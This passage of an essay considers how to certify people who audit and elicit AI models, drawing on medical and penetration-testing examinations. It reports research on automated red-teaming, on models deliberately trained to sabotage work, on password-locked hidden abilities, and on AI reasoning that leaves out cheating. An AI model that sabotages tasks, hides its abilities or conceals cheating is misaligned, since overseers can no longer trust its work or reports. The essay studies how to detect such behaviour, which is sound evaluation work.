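The 22-point gap doesn't show that automation would have helped everyone. Users chose their own methods, and those who could write a script were probably more experienced and determined than the rest, many of whom were only trying the site out. Some users may have turned to a script only after failing by hand, which would make automation look worse than it is. The researchers also had to infer who had used a script, mostly from the timing and number of requests and from language models' judgments. The researchers work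 for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible.

People did better on only 5 of the 30 challenges, and on each of those no more than about 20 users had automated anything. People who succeeded by hand were quicker, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 for scripts, but people have little reason to write a script for a challenge that takes two minutes. Mulla and colleagues suggest that scripts are best at systematic searching and people at creative leaps, but their times don't fit this neatly. People were faster by a median of 13 minutes on the challenges classed as systematic exploration, and scripts were faster by 12 minutes on those where the model was connected to another system, such as a database. The study is therefore weak evidence about which kinds of challenge suit people.

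It is better evidence that more attempts can't replace a good idea. Automated sessions averaged about 472 attempts and manual ones 8. Across the whole site, about 2 per cent of attempts succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, a session of 472 would almost never fail, yet users with scripts still failed on 30 per cent of the challenges they tried. One reason is that some challenges were much harder than others. Another is probably that trying hundreds of variations on a bad idea doesn't make it work. FAR.AI's experiment supports the same conclusion, because software carried out both halves of it and the attempts guided by experts succeeded far more often.

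### Whether software that probes has codified the skill

If software can do the probing, someone has arguably codified the skill. A skill can be codified as software, and several of these tools qualify. Anthropic has released Petri, an auditing agent that turns short written instructions into long probing conversations. Anyone can download it and run more of these conversations in a night than a red-teamer could hold by hand.

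AuditBench shows that software can supply part of the skill. The agent gained nothing from the three prompting tools when it had to operate them itself, but gained 16 to 23 points when a program operated them for it. The program helped by trying many different prompts and showing the agent all of the results, a rule that a trainee could learn from one line of a manual.

But a second language model wrote the varied prompts, and nobody can tell by inspecting that model how it chose them. The same is true of the agent. Its instructions are in plain English, but why it treated one reply as odd and passed over another depends on billions of numbers adjusted in training. When Ikuko Tanaka noticed the baker's twist, Matsushita's engineers could describe the movement and build it into a machine. A company that trains an agent to audit models gets a working auditor without anyone having identified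 the skill it uses. The agent's written reasoning may offer some clues, though AISI found that such reasoning often leaves out even cheating.

Collins's definitions oddly make a trained agent's auditing skill explicit, because he counts knowledge as explicit if a string can convey it, and a trained model is a very long string. One computer can pass it to another perfectly, but no person can learn auditing by reading it. His bicycle example had a similar split between machines and people, except that engineers who build a riding robot can write down the physics, while a trained agent's skill can be copied without anyone understanding it.

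Whether this gives auditors what they wanted from codification matters more than whether it counts as codification. A second team can repeat an agent's work far more exactly than a person's, and outsiders can check which version ran and with what instructions. But newcomers can't learn the agent's judgment from it, and examiners can't turn its contents into questions. If the underlying model changes, the agent's behavior may change too, and somebody has to test it again.

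The argument also leaves out the work that people still do around the software. Petri needs instructions about what to look for, and Sheshadri and colleagues attribute its poor results on AuditBench partly to the standard instructions, which concentrate on high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read Petri's summaries started testing for self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never did, and they probed the model only about a third as often. Whoever writes the instructions therefore determines much of what the software finds.

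People also judge the findings. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested this with five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, with scores and a summary report. The report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Samuel Bowman, who has the same role in Anthropic's real audits, then sorted all five models correctly within two hours. Tossing a coin for each model would give the right answer for all five one time in 32.

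Petri had recorded clear evidence against the other two. Its scores for individual transcripts were almost always right, but the few damning ones did not stand out in the averages because even the sound models misbehaved fairly often. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including scores for merely bizarre behaviour. Now that this method is known, a programmer could build it into Petri's next version, so this part of his contribution was not deeply tacit. How to tell sabotage from confusion in a strange transcript is harder to write down. The sabotaging models also did not conceal their behaviour, so the game was easy.

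Real audits are harder because nobody has planted a known objective for the auditors to find. In 2026, after security incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking task with no permitted solution, but as with the artifacts in transcripts, people had to see the failure before anyone could write the tests.

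Automation may also affect how people acquire the skill. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that the push to automate may limit opportunities to strengthen the human side of the work, and calls for tools that help red-teamers develop expertise. Bowman could pick out the telling transcripts partly because he had done real audits before. If agents take over all the routine conversations, newcomers will need another way to get that experience.

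### Planted faults as examination questions

Planted faults could provide some of it, and they would also give an examining board the ground truth it needs to count what a candidate missed. The sandbagging game shows why the exam should also include sound models, preferably with a few odd habits, and deduct marks for false accusations.

Agents could help examiners choose questions by showing which planted behaviours are easy to find. AuditBench's agent, using only chat, found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17. Examiners would therefore learn little from a candidate who found the first. They would also have to give every candidate the same access and time. Otherwise, as in Anthropic's first game, results would depend partly on what candidates were allowed to see.

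A model can be used in an examination only while candidates don't know its planted objective. Anthropic has released an open-source replication of the model from its reward-model game, which people can use for practice, but it can't be used to examine anyone who has read about it. An examining board would therefore need a steady supply of new models, and *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* warns that good and varied ones may take a lot of labour and creativity to build.

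According to the same essay, relying on planted faults alone is a greater danger, because researchers could end up with methods that work only on them. Examiners can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, and planting them leaves traces. For example, AuditBench's models were easier to audit when they had learned from documents, so the difficulty depended partly on how the researchers built them. The essay suggests also using models whose faults came to light after release, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for being sycophantic. Those faults are real, but a human candidate would probably have read about them in the news.

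## How medicine examines clinical judgment

Examiners in medicine have to decide whether a doctor is fit to treat patients, though nobody has fully written down how a good doctor judges a case. Since the 1970s they have tried written cases, actors playing patients, checklists and supervisors' opinions, and have measured how well each one works. They can also track which of the doctors they passed later get into trouble, which nobody has yet done for people who test AI models.

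### From knowing to doing

In 1990 George Miller argued that medical schools tested what students knew but paid too little attention to how they would behave with a patient. He divided clinical competence into four levels, arranged in a pyramid (Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith, 2019, *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education*). The same levels can describe an elicitor's competence.

| Level | Usual medical test | Equivalent for an elicitor |
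|---|---|---|
| Knows | Multiple-choice questions | Explain what a token budget is |
| Knows how | A written case with decisions to make | Read a failed run and say what to change |
| Shows how | A simulated patient | Raise a model's score under examination |
| Does | Observation at work | Run a real evaluation to a deadline |

Someone who had learned to talk like an elicitor, as Collins learned to talk like a physicist, might pass the two lower levels. But written tests can measure more than factual recall. Van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues report in *The assessment of professional competence* (2010) that what a test measures depends mainly on the task, and much less on whether candidates tick a box or write an essay. A multiple-choice question about a real transcript would therefore probably test an elicitor's judgment better than an essay on the definition of elicitation.

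They also cite evidence that written tests predict practical performance "to a large extent". Canadian results suggest a weaker connection. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007), in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, found a correlation of 0.40 between doctors' written and practical scores, or 0.47 after correcting for the unreliability of both tests. Even at the higher figure, written scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in practical scores.

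### Stations and simulated patients

The standard practical test is the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, which Harden and Gleeson described in 1979. Candidates move around a circuit of stations. At most stations they meet a simulated patient, a person trained to present the same history and symptoms to every candidate.

The Canadian licensing examination that Tamblyn and colleagues studied had 20 cases. A candidate spent 5 or 10 minutes with each patient while a doctor watched and filled in a checklist written for that case. The candidate then answered short written questions about the diagnosis and treatment. In three or four cases the examiners also assessed communication, for example when a terminally ill patient refused treatment. Khan, Gaunt and colleagues (2013), in *The Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*, describe the preparation this kind of examination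 needs, with separate teams to develop a bank of questions, train the examiners and train the patients.

The OSCE's inventors wanted to replace examinations that depended too much on one examiner's opinion of how a candidate handled one patient. They expected standard patients and objective marking to make the results more reliable. Standardisation turned out to affect reliability less than the number of different cases each candidate saw.

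### Why one case is not enough

In the 1970s Arthur Elstein and other researchers observed doctors and students thinking aloud as they questioned simulated patients. They hoped to learn how experts reason so that schools could teach it. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, experts and students used the same method of forming one or a few hypotheses early and then looking for evidence, but the experts' hypotheses were better. Research from that period also showed that a person's success on one case did not predict success on another.

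Medical educators call this case specificity. Van der Vleuten and colleagues say researchers have found it in almost every method of assessment. *Clinical Reasoning* reports little consistency in performance even between cases with the same diagnosis. The typical correlation between performance on two cases is 0.1 to 0.3, according to *Effectiveness of SNAPPS for improving clinical reasoning in postgraduates*, a trial of a technique for presenting cases. This is probably because a doctor's success depends heavily on what she knows about the particular problem and only a little on general reasoning ability.

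An examiner can allow for this by using more cases. Suppose that candidates' scores vary for two reasons. Some candidates are better than others across all cases (the person variance), and each candidate also does better on some cases than on others, for reasons that include luck (the case variance). Averaging over n cases divides the case variance by n and leaves the person variance unchanged, so

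reliability = person variance / (person variance + case variance / n)

Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely a second examination, with different cases, would reproduce the first one's results. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, give 0.80 as the usual minimum and say a licensing examination needs more.

With a person variance of 0.2 and a case variance of 0.8, scores on any two cases have a correlation of 0.2, in the middle of the typical range. The last column of the table is for a good candidate, whose true ability is half a standard deviation above the pass mark, and assumes normally distributed errors.

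| Cases | Reliability | Chance that the good candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 31% |
| 12 | 0.75 | 19% |
| 16 | 0.80 | 16% |
| 36 | 0.90 | 7% |

A candidate equally far below the pass mark would pass just as often, so even with 16 cases an examining board would wrongly certify about one in six such candidates. The number of cases needed also depends on how closely scores on different cases correlate. With a correlation of 0.3, 10 cases would give a reliability of 0.80, but with a correlation of 0.1 the board would need 36 cases to reach the same reliability.

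Real examinations often fall short of the usual minimum. *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* (Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, 2011) combined 188 estimates from 39 studies and found an average reliability across stations of 0.66. By the formula, an examination at that level would need about twice as many stations to reach 0.80.

Other methods improve with testing time in much the same way. Van der Vleuten (2018) gave these figures in a lecture. They differ in places from those he and Schuwirth published in 2005, which include a value of 0.93 for four hours of multiple choice, apparently a misprint.

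| Method | 1 hour | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Oral examination | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| OSCE | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Observation in practice | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The table shows that an old-fashioned oral examination can be about as reliable as an OSCE if it lasts as long and covers as much. It can't show which method is best, because each row comes from a single study. Van der Vleuten and colleagues conclude that medical schools may rely on subjective judgment if they collect enough of it.

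### Checklists and overall impressions

Examiners at a station can mark a candidate's actions against a checklist or rate her performance overall. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared the two methods on medical students, trainee family doctors and experienced family doctors who interviewed simulated patients. The experienced doctors got the best overall ratings but the lowest checklist scores. A checklist that gives a point for each question penalises a doctor who sees early what is wrong and skips the questions she no longer needs. *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (Hodges and colleagues, 2002) used recordings of 42 such doctors and students to study how experts' interviews differ.

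Later evidence is more favorable to checklists. Researchers who scored internal medicine trainees at 27 stations found only one where overall ratings rose with training and checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally. The 1999 result may therefore apply mostly to tasks such as interviewing, where an expert can reach an answer in fewer steps than a beginner.

In 2015 another group pooled 45 studies that had used both methods in simulations, many of them of surgery.

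| | Overall ratings | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Reliability across stations | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Checklist scores and overall ratings had a correlation of 0.76, so candidates who did well on one mostly did well on the other. Checklists had slightly better agreement between raters. Overall ratings were more consistent from station to station, which matters more to a board that can run only a few cases. Taken at face value, the figures mean that an examination marked by checklist would need about 80 per cent more stations to be as reliable as one marked by overall ratings, but the figures come from different sets of studies and their margins of error overlap.

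Checklists also affect how candidates prepare. When van der Vleuten and colleagues' medical school introduced OSCEs, students immediately began memorising the checklists. An elicitor who knew she would get a point for each technique she tried could try them all without reading a single transcript.

Overall ratings can hide bias, and a candidate who fails may not learn why. But *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* notes that a checklist often fails to explain poor performance too, since it doesn't show whether the candidate lacked knowledge, skill or reasoning. Overall ratings are still strong evidence that experienced doctors can recognise good judgment consistently enough to examine it, even when they have no list of what it consists of.

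### Whether scores predict complaints

A reliable examination could still measure the wrong thing. To check whether the Canadian practical examination did, Tamblyn and colleagues followed 3,424 doctors who took it between 1993 and 1996 and then worked in Ontario or Quebec. By March 2005, the medical regulators in those provinces had received 1,116 complaints about these doctors and, after investigating, judged 696 of the complaints valid.

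The researchers compared complaint rates between doctors whose scores were two standard deviations apart, adjusting for sex, specialty, country of training and province. A figure of 1.38 means that the lower-scoring doctors received valid complaints 38 per cent more often.

| Part of the examinations | Relative complaint rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Practical: communication | 1.38 | 1.18 to 1.62 |
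| Practical: gathering information | 0.98 | 0.83 to 1.16 |
| Practical: problem solving | 1.02 | 0.88 to 1.19 |
| Written: multiple choice | 1.25 | 1.03 to 1.50 |
| Written: clinical decisions | 1.51 | 1.25 to 1.84 |

Communication was the only part of the practical examination that predicted complaints. A written test of clinical decisions predicted them better than any practical score, including the score for problem solving, the part closest to diagnostic judgment. The written test had 36 to 40 short problems and covered only the steps where a doctor's mistake could harm the patient. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest choosing the tasks in practical stations the same way. An examiner of elicitors could likewise concentrate on the decisions that change a result, such as when to stop and whether to believe a surprising success.

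The communication score did this well even though it was based on only three or four cases and had a reliability of about 0.41. Tamblyn and colleagues estimated that a pass or fail decision on communication would need 10 to 14 cases, which by the formula would raise the reliability to roughly 0.7.

The study is still of little use for judging any one doctor. The quarter of doctors with the lowest communication scores had 4.26 valid complaints per 100 years of practice, and the highest-scoring quarter had 2.51. Complaint rates rose steadily as communication scores fell, with no sudden jump, so there is no natural pass mark in the data.

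Complaints are also an imperfect measure of bad medicine, because a patient may complain about rudeness but never discover a missed diagnosis. The Medical Council of Canada, which runs the examination, helped to pay for the study and employed some of the researchers. This is a reason for some caution, although the published results do include the two practical scores that predicted nothing. Other research has produced mixed results. In a review of 18 studies from medicine and other health professions, OSCE scores accounted for between 1.4 and 39.7 per cent of the variation in students' performance.

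### How the United States gave up its practical examination

From 2004, American medical students had to pass a similar test, Step 2 Clinical Skills, as part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Candidates saw 12 simulated patients for 15 minutes each, according to a defence of the examination from Albert Einstein College of Medicine. By the time the test ended, the fee was $1,300, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges, and candidates also had to travel to one of six cities.

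Lehman and Guercio (2013), in *The Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam*, argued that the test was a poor investment because nearly everyone passed. If 4 per cent of candidates failed, for example, candidates would together have paid $32,500 for each failure. In 2016 students petitioned on similar grounds to abolish the test for American graduates. But an examination with a low failure rate may still be useful, because schools may teach a skill better, and students may practise it more, when they know it will be tested. *Perceived Utility of the USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Examination* reports that more than three quarters of residency programmes, which train new doctors, took a pass into account when selecting applicants.

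The organisers suspended the test in March 2020 because of COVID-19, and in May they gave themselves 12 to 18 months to build a better one. On 26 January, USMLE (2021) announced it had no plans to bring the test back. In a podcast from USMLE (2021), David Johnson of the Federation of State Medical Boards, one of the sponsors, said the decision had no single cause, and named COVID-19, cost and doubts about the test's value. His colleague Chris Feddock added that a virtual version had raised problems with internet connections, supervision and equal access.

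The United States ran a national test of clinical skills for 16 years, then ended it without claiming that the skills no longer mattered or that examiners couldn't recognise them. Other parts of the licensing examination still assess some of these skills, for example through computer simulations of cases, but USMLE concedes that these parts don't replace the test. A certificate for elicitors is likely to draw the same complaints about cost and high pass rates.

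### Watching people at work

Only observation at work can assess the top level of Miller's pyramid. In one common method, the mini-clinical evaluation exercise, a supervisor briefly watches a trainee with a real patient, then questions and rates her. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth estimate that 7 to 11 overall ratings of this general kind are enough for a reliable assessment. But supervisors who already know a trainee may partly be repeating their general opinion of her, which would make their ratings look more reliable without making them more accurate.

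In 2005 the Dutch educationalist Olle ten Cate proposed a more practical question for supervisors, which is how far they would trust the trainee with a particular task. He called such tasks entrustable professional activities. Discharging a patient from hospital is one example. A trainee usually progresses through five levels of supervision:

1. She may only watch.
2. She may act with a supervisor in the room.
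3. She may act alone if a supervisor can come quickly.
4. She may act without supervision.
5. She may supervise others.

An evaluation team could use the same levels. A new elicitor might soon run an existing harness alone but still need a colleague beside her when she decides which failures are real. Her team leader might wait much longer before letting her declare that a model has reached its limit without supervision. Supervisors already make these decisions informally, so recording them would take little extra work. But a supervisor may trust a trainee too early because the team is short of staff, and someone reading the record couldn't tell.

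Entrustment partly answers critics of competency lists, who object that schools break judgment into fragments and then assume that a trainee who passes each one can do the whole job. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth warn that "atomisation may lead to trivialisation". *Programmatic assessment* compares this approach to factory production, with students completing one small module after another.

An elicitor could correctly establish a baseline, vary a prompt and read a log, but never connect a strange passage in the log with a fault in the scaffold. Checklists are still useful for finding gaps. A supervisor who rates a talented elicitor highly overall may overlook that she tunes on her test data, but a checklist would catch it.

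Van der Vleuten and his colleagues propose combining the methods in what they call programmatic assessment. They compare a single assessment to a biopsy, which samples only one spot. A school therefore collects many small judgments over months or years, from written tests, simulations and supervisors, and never bases a decision about a student on just a few of them. The approach suits evaluation teams whose members work together every day. It is much harder to apply to someone who works alone or for a small organisation, and outsiders must trust that the employer's supervisors were honest about their own staff.

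### A certificate for elicitors

For these reasons, a certificate that strangers could rely on would need an examination outside the workplace. One possible design has sixteen one-day cases, which would give a reliability of 0.80 if elicitors vary as the doctors in the example do. In each case, the candidate would get a model, some tasks, a computing budget and a stated purpose.

| Cases | What the candidate faces | What raters look for |
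|---|---|---|
| 5 | A model with an ability hidden behind a password | The share of the hidden ability she recovers |
| 3 | A model that is already doing its best | Whether she stops, and avoids claiming hidden ability |
| 4 | A faulty setup, such as a scaffold that discards messages or a grader that rejects right answers | Faults found and false alarms |
| 2 | Old transcripts with artifacts that several teams have confirmed | Real results separated from spurious ones |
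| 2 | A threat to investigate and more possible tests than time | The choice of tests, and the honesty of the report |

The first fourteen cases have known answers, so a clerk or a computer could do some of the marking. Raters would also judge how the candidate worked, because someone who recovered the hidden ability by a lucky guess might not do it again. For the last two cases, which have no known answers, raters would have to rely on their own judgment alone.

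The raters should be practising elicitors from several organisations, and none should rate a candidate from their own. Afterwards, they could read each candidate's logs and report without knowing the candidate's name. A statistician or an expert in the tasks' subject could help write the cases, even if they have never elicited a model.

One rater per case would be enough if a different person rated each case. If disagreement between raters made up a quarter of the case variance, sixteen cases with one rater each would still have a reliability of 0.80, but eight cases with two raters each would have only about 0.70, for the same number of ratings. Adding a second rater to all sixteen cases would raise the reliability only to 0.82. Brannick and colleagues found that using two examiners generally helps, but here the money would be better spent on another case.

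Nobody has published the cost of such an examination. The prices in the estimate below are invented, except for the computing cost of $10 a run, which is the average AISI reported for long hacking tasks.

| Item | Assumption | One case | Sixteen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's time | One day at $800 | $800 | $12,800 |
| Computing | 50 runs at $10 | $500 | $8,000 |
| Rating | Two hours at $150 | $300 | $4,800 |
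| Building the case | $20,000 shared by 40 candidates | $500 | $8,000 |
| Total | | $2,100 | $33,600 |

Excluding the candidate's own time, each case would cost $1,300, as much as American medical students paid for their whole practical examination. A large AI company could afford this, but a small nonprofit might not want to spend $33,600 and more than three working weeks on one employee.

Shorter cases would help. Medical examiners once used long, elaborate written cases, but van der Vleuten and colleagues report that these added little compared with short cases that went straight to the key decision. A candidate doesn't need a whole day to explain why a particular run failed. If twelve of the sixteen cases took two hours each and the other four still took a day, the examination would last seven days. Those four should stay long because a candidate who runs out of time can't show whether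 she knows when to stop.

Sixteen cases is a guess, because nobody has measured how much an elicitor's performance varies from case to case. AISI's complaint that elicitation methods transfer poorly between models and tasks suggests that it may vary a lot. If scores on two cases had a correlation of 0.5, a candidate would need only four cases, which would cost $8,400. If the correlation were 0.1, the candidate would need 36, which would cost $75,600. A board should therefore run a pilot, with perhaps 30 elicitors each trying the same six cases, before it sets the length of the examination or charges for it.

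The correlations would also show what the certificate should cover. If candidates who did well on hacking tasks did no better than average on biology tasks, a general certificate in elicitation would mislead the people who relied on it, and the board should certify each field separately.

### Where elicitation differs from medicine

When an actor plays a patient with appendicitis, every examiner marks against the same right answer, because doctors agree about what appendicitis is. Examiners of elicitors can use models with hidden abilities or planted objectives, where the right answers are known, but nobody has the right answers for an ordinary new model. This makes it harder to check the examination against elicitors' later work. An elicitor who underestimates a model may never find out, whereas 17 per cent of the Canadian doctors had at least one valid complaint on file. The closest substitute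 for such complaints would be METR's proposal that a second team try to improve on the first team's results. With enough of these second attempts, a board could find out whether certified elicitors miss less than uncertified ones.

Medicine also has many senior doctors who can act as examiners. Overall ratings work because the raters have long experience and have seen how their own patients fared. Few elicitors have more than a few years' experience, and most of the best ones work for a handful of companies and institutes, so examiners and candidates may be competitors or may have trained each other. If the examiners all share a blind spot, such as a type of scaffold that none of them has tried, they will give each other's candidates high marks and the examination will look reliable. Planting faults, so that the right answers are known, reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because the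 same people would choose the faults.

The biggest difference from medicine is that models change much faster than patients. Tamblyn and colleagues could compare results from a mid-1990s examination with complaints up to 2005 because patients had not changed much in between. By the time anyone finished such a study of elicitors, the models in the examination would be many generations old. Cases would also go out of date before they had paid for themselves. If only 10 candidates could use each case instead of 40, the cost of sixteen cases would rise from $33,600 to $57,600. Even in medicine, the sponsors of Step 2 Clinical Skills expected newer assessment methods to overtake their redesigned test before they could launch it.

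Examiners of elicitors would have some advantages over medical examiners. They could give every candidate an identical copy of a model, whereas no actor can play a patient identically over a long day. They could also keep a complete log for raters to check. To measure how quickly the skill goes out of date, they could ask some certificate holders to take a few new cases every six months. If the holders' old scores no longer predicted their results on new models after a year, the certificate should expire after a year.

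## How security testing certifies penetration testers

Penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into a client's computer systems. It is closer to AI red-teaming than any other craft that already has certificates, because the tester imitates an attacker, works to a deadline and may never learn what she missed. Few clients can judge her skill themselves, so employers and governments rely on certificates. The main ones require candidates to break into working machines. This tests skill much more directly than a written exam does, but the examiners choose machines they know to be vulnerable.

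### A day and a night of breaking in

The training company OffSec awards the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) certificate. Candidates connect to a private network over the internet and have 23 hours and 45 minutes to attack six machines under remote supervision. Three are standalone machines worth 20 points each, 10 for getting in and 10 for taking full control. The other three form a simulated office network worth 40 points, which candidates enter with a username and password, as if a break-in had already begun. Candidates need 70 of the 100 points to pass.

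Each target contains a file whose contents prove that the candidate got in. She must submit the contents with a screenshot taken from a command line on the machine itself, and she gets no points for reading the file any other way. An examiner therefore needs little judgment to decide whether an attack worked.

She then has another 24 hours to write a report that would let a competent reader repeat every step. In its advice to candidates, OffSec gives documentation a weight of 33 per cent, compared with 12 for identifying vulnerabilities and 11 for exploiting systems. Since all 100 points are assigned to machines, the weighting presumably means that a candidate who documents an attack badly loses the points for it. In SpecterOps' *Getting the Most Value Out of the OSCP* (2025), a practitioner regrets that OffSec grades the report more on accuracy than on quality. A pass therefore shows minimum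 technical competence, but not that the tester can explain a finding to a client.

OffSec bans AI chatbots and software that finds and exploits weaknesses automatically from its examination. Candidates may use most of Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks, on only one machine. These rules make it easier to tell what candidates can do by themselves, but they make the examination less like the job.

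OffSec advises OSCP candidates to spend two or three hours on each stand-alone machine and then move on to another. Elicitors have no written stopping rule like this. The rule works because every exam machine can be broken into, whereas a client's network or a new AI model may have no serious weakness left to find. The OSCP therefore doesn't test whether a candidate would recognise such a system.

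### CREST's three levels

CREST, a British nonprofit body, accredits testing companies and examines individual testers. It recommends about 2,500 hours of experience for its Practitioner examinations, 6,000 for the Registered level and 10,000 for the Certified level, but doesn't require it. It lists the fees as £275, £600 and £1,600 respectively.

| Examination | Written knowledge | Written judgment | Performance |
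|---|---|---|---|
| OSCP | None | A report on the candidate's own attacks | 23¾ hours |
| CREST Registered Penetration Tester | Some multiple-choice and short answers within the practical | None | 2½ hours |
| CREST Certified Tester (Infrastructure) | 1 hour of multiple choice | 2 hours on an invented case | 3 hours |

In the Registered examination, candidates look for "trophies". One of CREST's sample questions gives a machine's address and asks for a value stored in a file with "trophy" or "secret" in its name. Candidates must score at least 60 per cent in each of infrastructure and web applications, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. This rule is sensible if testers' success varies from case to case as much as doctors' does.

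The Certified examination adds a written scenario on planning a test, judging risk and writing up findings. CREST's assessors mark the scenario, whereas a computer marks the practical. Candidates must score about two thirds on each part.

CREST redesigned this examination in 2024. Candidates used to take the practical in hotels, on their own laptops, and an assessor had to check the set-up. They now go to commercial test centres, where they use a machine with the tools already installed and the invigilator has no technical role. The hands-on part lasts 3 hours instead of 3½, although the syllabus has grown to include more on cloud services and macOS. Standard machines make conditions more equal, but candidates no longer have to show that they can prepare their own tools. CREST acknowledges in *TOP TIPS CCT Practical exam* (2024) that it evaluates these skills in "an artificial environment".

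Candidates may upload files before the practical, so they can bring notes. The examination therefore tests their memory of techniques less than their ability to choose and apply the right one on a network they haven't seen.

### What CHECK adds to an examination

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs CHECK, a scheme that approves companies to test government systems and critical infrastructure. CHECK used to accept testers who had passed approved examinations. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), as revised in November 2024, requires professional titles from the UK Cyber Security Council instead. Team members need the title of Practitioner, and team leaders need at least the higher title of Principal. According to CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing*, existing leaders had until March 2025 to comply and existing members until March 2026.

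A tester still needs a technical examination to get a title, but assessors also consider her other professional abilities. The UK Cyber Security Council's *Standard of Professional Competence and Commitment* (2023) lists topics for interviews at the two highest levels, with the instruction that interviewers shouldn't use the list as a checklist. For example, a candidate must be able to decide whether a finding is serious enough to tell the client at once, at the end of the day or in the final report. The two levels differ partly in adjectives, so a Principal needs a "good understanding" of how a test proceeds from start to finish, while a Chartered tester, one level up, needs an "excellent" one. An experienced interviewer may know the difference, but a new interviewer couldn't learn it from the document.

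CHECK also regulates how tests are run. Every test has a named leader who is qualified in the relevant field, can be reached throughout the test and takes responsibility for the report. Companies may assign mentors to inexperienced testers. The Cyber Scheme's *Becoming a CHECK Provider* says that a company applying to join must supply two recent reports written by its proposed leader. The NCSC can also obtain reports from later tests.

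Those later reports show why examinations aren't enough. Cradduck (2025), in *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*, writes that the NCSC found too many reports were still "tool output dumps", or lists of whatever the scanning software had printed. The NCSC now reviews reports more often, and a leader whose report falls short may lose CHECK status. The team leaders had all passed approved examinations, but the NCSC had to read real reports to find the problem. Either the examinations hadn't tested report writing well, or people who could write a good report under examination didn't do so at work.

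The standard leaves some judgment to testers. They must test for "all obvious potential vulnerabilities" within the agreed scope. Annexes illustrate what this means, but testers may still disagree about what is obvious. METR's protocol has the same difficulty, since people may disagree about which failures have an obvious fix.

### A certificate that lasts three years

The UK Cyber Security Council's *UK CSC update on UK CSC Professional Registration and Re-Validation Requirements* (2025) requires anyone with a security-testing title to hold a valid technical certificate, renewed every three years. CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)* repeats this rule and adds 75 hours of professional development over the same period. Cradduck describes a looser rule, under which a tester whose certificate is valid when she applies for the title is covered for three years, even if the certificate expires sooner. The Council's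 letter is the better authority because the Council awards the titles.

Three years is a reasonable term for a certificate in skills that change slowly. NCSC's *CHECK Service Provision Guidelines* describes an early version of the scheme that examined testers on UNIX, Windows NT, network protocols, testing tools and firewalls. Windows NT is no longer in use, but CREST still examines UNIX and network protocols. In Inie and colleagues' study, by contrast, jailbreaks sometimes stopped working within a week. A three-year certificate in AI red-teaming would have to test something more durable than knowledge of particular prompts.

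### Whether a pass predicts good testing

CREST claims that the industry and its clients recognise its examinations as "the best indication of knowledge, skill and competence". But CREST sells the examinations, and recognition doesn't show that they measure skill accurately. Neither OffSec's examination guide nor CREST's notes for candidates gives a pass rate or cites a study comparing the flaws that certified and uncertified testers find. Medical examiners have some evidence of this kind from the Canadian study of complaints against doctors.

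The number of separate problems in an exam gives some idea of how reliable its result might be. The OSCP has roughly four cases: three stand-alone machines and one network. Four would be far too few in medicine, though testers may vary less from case to case than doctors do. CREST's Registered exam has 160 marks, and its sample questions are worth 2 to 10 marks each, so it probably includes at least 16 tasks. Its result should therefore depend less on luck, but short tasks can't test whether a candidate would combine several small weaknesses into one serious attack.

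A more direct check would be to give the same system to two testers who work separately. Suppose that one finds 12 real flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second tester found half of the first one's flaws, so as a rough guess she found half of all the flaws, which would make

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

flaws in total. Together the testers found 16, so about 4 would remain. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the testers search independently. Two people who prepared for the same certificate probably look in the same places, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate of missed flaws too low.

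If an issuing body repeated this with many pairs, it could learn whether its certificate holders find more than other testers do, and how much they tend to miss. METR's proposed second attempts could produce similar figures for AI evaluation.

### The 2020 examination leak

In August 2020, hundreds of files appeared on GitHub and Dropbox, some carrying the name of NCC Group, a large British testing company and CREST member. Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data* reported that the files gave step-by-step guidance on passing CREST's examinations, and that another account had posted multiple-choice questions with answers. CREST suspended its two Certified Tester examinations for up to a month while it reviewed them, according to Vumetric's *CREST cancels two UK infosec accreditation exams* (2020).

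CREST appointed an investigator from outside the security industry. Muncaster reports in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* that the investigator reviewed about 400 files, found 25 that caused concern and interviewed 22 people in confidence. After a year, CREST concluded that some NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and their confidentiality agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. One employee had improperly discussed the examinations, and another person had written notes based on them. CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as the employer and imposed new security requirements on it, but did not expel it.

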